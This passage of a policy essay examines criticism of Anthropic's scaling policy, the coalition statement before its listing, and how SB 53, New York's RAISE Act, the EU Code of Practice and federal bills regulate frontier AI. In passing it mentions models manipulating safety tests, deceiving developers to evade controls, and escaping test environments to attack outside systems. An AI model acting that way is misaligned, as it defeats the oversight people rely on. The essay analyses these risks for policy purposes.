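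Anthropic also admits that it can't guarantee safety. On known biological and chemical weapons, it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations but "cannot make guarantees", because attackers keep adapting. On sabotage by AI systems, it gives a more troubling reason: models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. On automated research, it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

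These admissions answer much of the charge that the policy sounds too certain, but most of them are in a long table, where a busy reader may miss them. In the introduction, Anthropic describes the industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and two paragraphs later it says it can't commit to following them on its own. Readers have to combine the two statements to see that Anthropic isn't promising to keep the risk reliably low, whereas Campos wanted companies to say so explicitly.

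### The statements before Anthropic's listing

The charge of misleading people reached a much wider audience in November 2026. A coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that power could end up in few hands. They also accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

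Constantin reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre describes itself as joining a coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's website are the centre's.

About ninety people had signed it, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Other signatories included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project; the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible.

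Verdon and PauseAI presumably disagree about whether Anthropic is moving too fast. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but share a fear of any company that comes to see its own dominance as good for everyone. The list is therefore good evidence that prominent people from opposing camps distrust Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that its scaling policy understates the risk, since many signatories have no special knowledge of that subject.

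Constantin also set out the centre's more detailed charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it "quietly" dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic did drop the commitments, but not quietly. It explained the change in the introduction to the new policy, and the press covered it widely. "Quietly" better describes smaller changes, such as the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, for which GovAI could find no explanation.

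The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the same day, in support of the same statement. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair and a signatory, wrote that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning of extinction in public while going "pedal-to-the-metal" on self-improving AI in private. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said the company's safety commitments were "not worth the blogs they are posted on". He wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for binding laws requiring its competitors to stop too.

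The institute was a little careless in its supporting material. It quoted a sentence about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" that doesn't appear in the published statement. It also accused Anthropic of "removing key tripwires" for self-improving AI, but Anthropic kept a threshold for automated research and had announced eight days earlier that it had met that threshold. Anthropic did remove most of what it would once have had to do after meeting the threshold, which is arguably a more serious complaint.

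Most of the institute's evidence also came from Anthropic's public statements, which doesn't fit the idea that the company said one thing in public and another in private. The main exception was a leaked 2023 investor presentation in which the company described a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". That same year, it publicly warned that using advanced AI for AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks.

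### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic has mostly defended itself in general terms. After the listing, a spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company had tried to show that a careful AI developer can also "succeed commercially", and to get its rivals to compete on safety. On the day of the listing, its president, Daniela Amodei, said Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left in September over safety concerns.

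When Coxon resigned, he accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy.

Anthropic's claim about its safeguards and its critics' claim that it isn't safe could both be true, because Anthropic is comparing itself with its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's own panel had given Anthropic the highest overall score of nine companies a few months earlier. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still fall short of what is needed. He expects people's opinions of Anthropic to depend on how hard they think the problem is. He thinks Anthropic could succeed if careful operations and a sincere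 concern for safety are mostly enough, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

Some critics reject even the comparison. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This is hearsay about an unknown number of people. Researchers might also choose the leading company because it is likely to build the most dangerous system first, even if it is more careful than the others.

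### Does a frank warning reassure people?

The signatories' complaint partly defends Anthropic. They object that it builds the technology despite warning of catastrophe, so they accept that it gives warnings, which a company that wanted people to think AI was harmless would not do. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported that the company's share filing had more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". The Future of Life Institute itself quoted Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above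 10%.

But people can believe both that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic has the danger under control. Frank warnings correct the idea that AI is harmless, but they may strengthen the idea that Anthropic can handle the danger, because a company that talks openly about a danger seems trustworthy. This is the main complaint in *Anthropic delenda est* by Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch and signed the statement. She accuses Anthropic of "safety washing" and argues that it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it, which nobody knows to be true.

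People may also discount the warnings when they see what the companies do. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both companies called for a global slowdown in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. Someone who noticed this could reasonably conclude that the companies didn't mean it. Investors are also used to long lists of risks in prospectuses, which lawyers include partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

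Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and another signatory, argues that Anthropic is less frank when it matters. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he describes an interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Hubinger has answered the same question in writing: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

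One evasive answer to Cooper doesn't outweigh several long essays on the danger, but more people probably see a television interview than read an essay or a Risk Report. Anthropic could therefore give experts an accurate picture and everyone else a more comfortable one. Soares isn't sure whether it is moral to build such a technology because others would do it less safely. He is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances, and answering Cooper plainly would have been an easy first step.

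Campos feared that readers would underestimate the risk of catastrophe, but criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, suggests that they may overlook other risks. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that since its first policy, Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current systems can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf argues that Anthropic has marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Anthropic does state in version 3.0 that catastrophic risks aren't the only ones it considers important, and that it handles other concerns elsewhere, but the policy's name doesn't convey this.

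Anthropic's best defence against future charges of misleading the public is its promise to disclose in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it keeps that promise, it will not be to blame when readers infer that the risk is low. But the ratings it has revised so far went from very low to low, so nobody knows yet whether it would publish an alarming one.

### What readers actually believe

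Neither Campos nor the federation supported their predictions about readers with a survey or an experiment. The federation was cautious, writing only that the policies "might reduce the urgency for government intervention". Campos was more specific about how this would happen. He thought an extremely ambitious version of the policies would make good law and a weak version bad law, but that policymakers would struggle to tell them apart because the difference would lie in details the companies hadn't quantified. He expected companies to push for the weak version, and policymakers to accept it because it seemed to offer safety without sacrificing capabilities.

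This is plausible, but so is Hubinger's opposite prediction that weak early rules would lead to better ones. Several governments have since regulated frontier developers, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the policies.

The best evidence that anyone was misled comes from people close to Anthropic. As Habryka and GovAI described, some of them believed the company had bound itself to pause, and made decisions about their careers or support on that basis. Nolan reported that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community because of the company's founding mission, so the signatories' claim about courting employees has some basis. But these people were wrong about what Anthropic had promised, which is different from misjudging the size of the risk. Many joined or supported the company because they thought the risk was enormous.

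City AM's article is a smaller piece of evidence. It described the scaling policy as setting out "when to slow development or strengthen safeguards" seven months after Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause. The description is partly true, since the company still promises to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. But a newspaper reader would probably think a rule requires Anthropic to slow down whenever its models become too dangerous. A single newspaper sentence doesn't show how common this mistake is.

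A survey experiment could test fairly easily whether the policies mislead the public. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either the real introduction to a policy or the same text with Campos's admission at the top. They would then ask both groups whether they thought anyone had shown the company's models to be low-risk, and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate AI. If 40% of the people who read the real text thought someone had shown the risk to be low, compared with 30% of those who read the admission, a study with about 360 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could read only the policy's name, to test the argument about names.

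Legislators are harder to study because there are few of them and they also hear from staff, lobbyists and constituents. A researcher could search hearings and draft bills for cases where a legislator cited a company's policy as a reason for weaker rules or as a model for stronger ones.

The critics have not tested their claims about readers' beliefs or about the demand for regulation. The defence that Anthropic's warnings correct any false impression is also untested, since printing a warning doesn't prove that anyone has absorbed it. Anthropic could pay for the experiment itself, and if Campos's admission changed what people believe, Anthropic would have a good reason to put it on the first page.

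## Whether law repairs the defects

Early critics and defenders of scaling policies also disagreed about how legislators would respond to them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Paul Christiano, who ran the research centre that ARC Evals then belonged to, expected the policies to make good laws easier to pass. Campos expected legislators to copy a weak version. The Federation of American Scientists argued that private commitments could not replace public policy. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that resemble the policies, which gives some evidence about who was right.

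### What each side predicted

Hubinger imagined that companies would first promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain abilities, until they met specified safety conditions, and that governments would then turn those promises into law. By the time a model might be able to take power from people, regulators would require its developer to stop unless it could show that it understood the model well enough to rule out hidden deception. Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which most companies had accepted a standard and a few had not, because the remedy is obvious. He also believed that political victories make further victories easier, so even passing a law with acknowledged gaps would make those gaps easier to close later.

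Christiano was more guarded, doubting that every company would adopt a policy voluntarily or that anyone would properly oversee those that did. He thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to offer, but he expected the policies to give outsiders something specific to argue about and to show legislators what was already feasible. His view implies that the eventual laws should go further than the policies.

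The federation expected gaps to remain until governments filled them. These predictions are partly compatible with Campos's. Companies' written policies could lead to a law sooner but also make it weaker if legislators copied them.

### California's SB 53

California's legislators did use the policies as a reason to regulate. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public. This is very close to the argument Hubinger expected to persuade governments.

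SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework on their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

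The act took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

A developer can satisfy most of these requirements by describing what it does, however little that is. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also withdraw a commitment by publishing a revised framework with a justification. If it discovered a serious catastrophic risk from a model already in use, the act itself would not require it to reduce that risk. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, said it "does a little, not enough".

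Enforcing a company's own promises without setting a minimum also gives the company a reason to promise less. An auditor could show that a developer had broken a commitment to block 99% of requests for help with weapons, but could hardly show that it had broken a commitment to use "appropriate" filters. So the act may reward the loose wording that critics had complained about. The incentive is probably weak while the fines are small, but the damage to a company's reputation from being found to have broken the law could be much greater than the fines.

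SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody has reported a physical injury from the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require it to report the incident.

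The act's defenders reply that it was supposed to produce evidence before anyone wrote stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, warns that early rules may lock in bad practices and late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the government ways to check their claims. This is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure. But the report also accepts that California needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents, so the state has only begun to build the means of verifying what companies tell it.

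### Who weakened the law

SB 53 is the kind of law Campos had warned about, one that mostly requires leading companies to carry on as before. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the legislature weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, and an analysis for the California Assembly acknowledged changes made to answer opponents' concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill and wrote that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

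The companies took different positions, though. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and had not been the main obstacle to a stronger bill. He is defending his own company, but the claim fits Anthropic's public support for the bill.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the version that the legislature passed in 2025, which required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A court could have decided what "unreasonable" meant, so the developer would no longer have been the final judge of its own safety. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amended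 act replaces the prohibition with duties modelled on California's. The loss of the prohibition is probably the best single piece of evidence for Campos's prediction. The amended act is stricter than California's law in some smaller ways, such as requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and it also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

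### Europe asks for more

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or society. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter is much closer to what Campos wanted than either American law.

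A company that signs this chapter must follow a structured process for identifying risks and must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm, though it may express them in words. It decides in advance which risks it will accept, using measurable tiers of model capability, and adds a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead.

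| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act with the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined risk limits | No; the developer describes its own thresholds | No; same approach | The developer must define acceptable risk, but chooses the level |
| Systematic search for hazards | No; the act lists the dangers it covers | No; similar list | Yes, with four compulsory risks |
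| Safety margin | No | No | Yes, of a size the developer justifies |
| Outside review | The developer describes its use of assessors | Same approach, plus a state oversight office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; regulators can also test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
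| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million in Europe, which is 300 times the maximum for one violation in California. European regulators can also order a company to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market, a power that neither American act gives a regulator.

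The European rules still leave the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to the developer. The Code sets no limit itself. It requires a company to state and justify the risk it accepts, but a company that tolerates ten times as much risk as its rival can still comply if the regulator finds its reasons adequate. The tiers must refer to capabilities but need not include any probability of harm. The Code is still a real improvement, because it lets a regulator question how much risk a company accepts.

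Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signatories send their full reports to the regulator but publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce the risk, so outsiders may learn less about the reasoning than the regulator. The Act's duties depend on a model reaching the European market, so a model that a company builds only for its own researchers may not be covered.

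### What Washington has overridden

The federal government has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws, but no statute yet does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House followed with proposals for Congress in March. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft statement arguing that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

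EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's act is still due to begin in January. But federal pressure may affect state laws even without a legal victory. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled.

Congress could override state laws, and the leading bill would do so selectively. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a version of its frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said in *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that the June draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that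 tests AI models, which had been receiving $15 million.

The FRONTIER Act would correct some of SB 53's omissions. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and rules for licensing outside verifiers. A company could then no longer comply just by accurately describing a bad policy. The bill's list of critical incidents also includes loss of control even if no one is injured, so it would more plausibly have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

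In return, the June draft would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Trahan has since suggested a compromise in which federal law sets minimum requirements and states can keep more protective laws. The question passes to a Democratic-majority House in January.

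### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy overlaps heavily with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53 and other laws. The framework covers some dangers that the scaling policy leaves out. For instance, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons, so a developer can't drop them from its legal framework as easily as Anthropic dropped them from its scaling policy in February.

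SB 53 obliges a company to follow the framework it publishes under the act. If that document is Anthropic's separate compliance framework rather than its scaling policy, the company can change the scaling policy without having to justify the change to California. The law therefore did little to protect the promise to pause. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have withdrawn it by publishing a new version and explaining why, much as it did with the scaling policy.

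Calvin called the compliance framework weaker than the scaling policy and said that Anthropic was the first company to create such an alternative. He also said that the framework doesn't bind Anthropic's internal use of models. If he is right, this is a serious gap, because the danger from automated AI research arises mainly inside companies.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. But the law doesn't require the framework to set a rule. A company could write that senior staff will consider the evidence and decide what to do. The state could then penalise it only if it broke that procedure, even if the decision was dangerous. Calvin's criticism therefore applies to the law as much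 as to Anthropic.

Amodei's defence that Anthropic needs flexibility has some merit, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal in its scaling policy would probably set easier goals. With two documents, Anthropic can keep ambitious goals in one and enforceable duties in the other. But readers then need to know which document a promise is in, because the law does not strengthen promises in the voluntary one.

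### The bill Anthropic drafted

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Companies' proposals had already drawn suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had found that an OpenAI plan described the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. In June, Anthropic had presented its own plan as a testing regime like the one for aircraft, so safety advocates had reason to expect something tougher.

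Under the draft, outside evaluators would examine developers' models and practices. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

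The critics' main objections were these:

- **Evaluators could certify themselves.** Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the June draft in Congress, expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- **Dangerous models would be hard to block.** The court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
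- **States would lose power.** The draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- **The rules could not adapt.** The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten them.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He credited it with better provisions on companies' security, containment failures and automated AI research. Those subjects are important, but strong duties are worth less if the evaluator depends on the developer for business and the regulator can rarely act on the evaluator's findings.

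Anthony Cimino of Anthropic replied within days that the company would support overriding state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He said the draft would change to make clear that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He wrote that the power to block a model was substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful test, but not one so strict that nobody could ever use the power. He pointed out that the damage thresholds came from California law, and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

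Mowshowitz was unconvinced. Cimino had compared the blocking power to emergency orders against unsafe workplaces, but under those rules a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has responded. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take down an AI model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He also took the danger of abuse seriously. The government had already used such a power informally against Claude Fable 5, which he thought it had done very badly, and he thought a formal power with quick access to the courts would protect companies better.

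If the government wrongly blocks a model for two weeks, its developer loses some revenue and its customers have to use something else, but if a court wrongly leaves a dangerous model available for that long, the public could suffer a harm that no later ruling can undo. This difference favours allowing a short suspension on modest evidence, with a stricter test for anything longer. That arrangement would also address Anthropic's fear of abuse better than an open-ended power would, since an official acting out of spite would have to justify the decision to a judge within days.

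### Which predictions held up

Hubinger and Christiano were right that the policies would help start regulation. California's legislators openly cited them, and Anthropic, whose policy came first, supported the bill. The fear that the policies would make legislators complacent has little support so far. Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, but he did not argue that companies already had the danger under control. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models without adequately considering whether they were used in risky settings.

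Hubinger's second claim, that weak laws lead to stronger ones, is beginning to look right in California. In September 2026, Newsom signed two auditing laws. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. They improve the supply of competent auditors, although SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire one.

In November, California proposed going further in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under the new recommendations, officials rather than companies would set baseline standards, and independent testing would be required throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build better AI. If the legislature adopted all this, California would have moved in about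 two years from publishing companies' policies to overruling them.

But these are recommendations, and SB 53 may have done little to bring them about. The governor's office justified them by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Legislators might have reacted just as strongly to those incidents even if no company had published a scaling policy. At most, SB 53 gave legislators a text to amend and an office that already received reports.

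Campos was largely right about the first American laws. Both let the developer choose its thresholds and judge its own safeguards, and New York dropped a rule that would have let a court decide. He was too pessimistic about Europe, where the Code includes a search for hazards, criteria for acceptable risk set in advance, and a safety margin. Christiano hoped that laws would demand more than companies volunteered, and this has happened mainly in Europe.

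The federation's view has held up best, partly because it was the safest prediction. Law has added things that no company could supply by itself: a penalty for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, protection for employees who report dangers, and duties that bind even companies that never wanted a policy. It has done less to fix the original defects. No legislature has set a limit on catastrophic risk, so developers still decide how much is acceptable, though in Europe a regulator can question their decisions. The American laws also barely address structural risks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident, which excludes a gradual loss of human influence, and the law does not limit how fast competing companies may develop AI. California's proposed cap on self-improving AI would be a first attempt at such a limit, but it could bind only companies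 within the state's jurisdiction.
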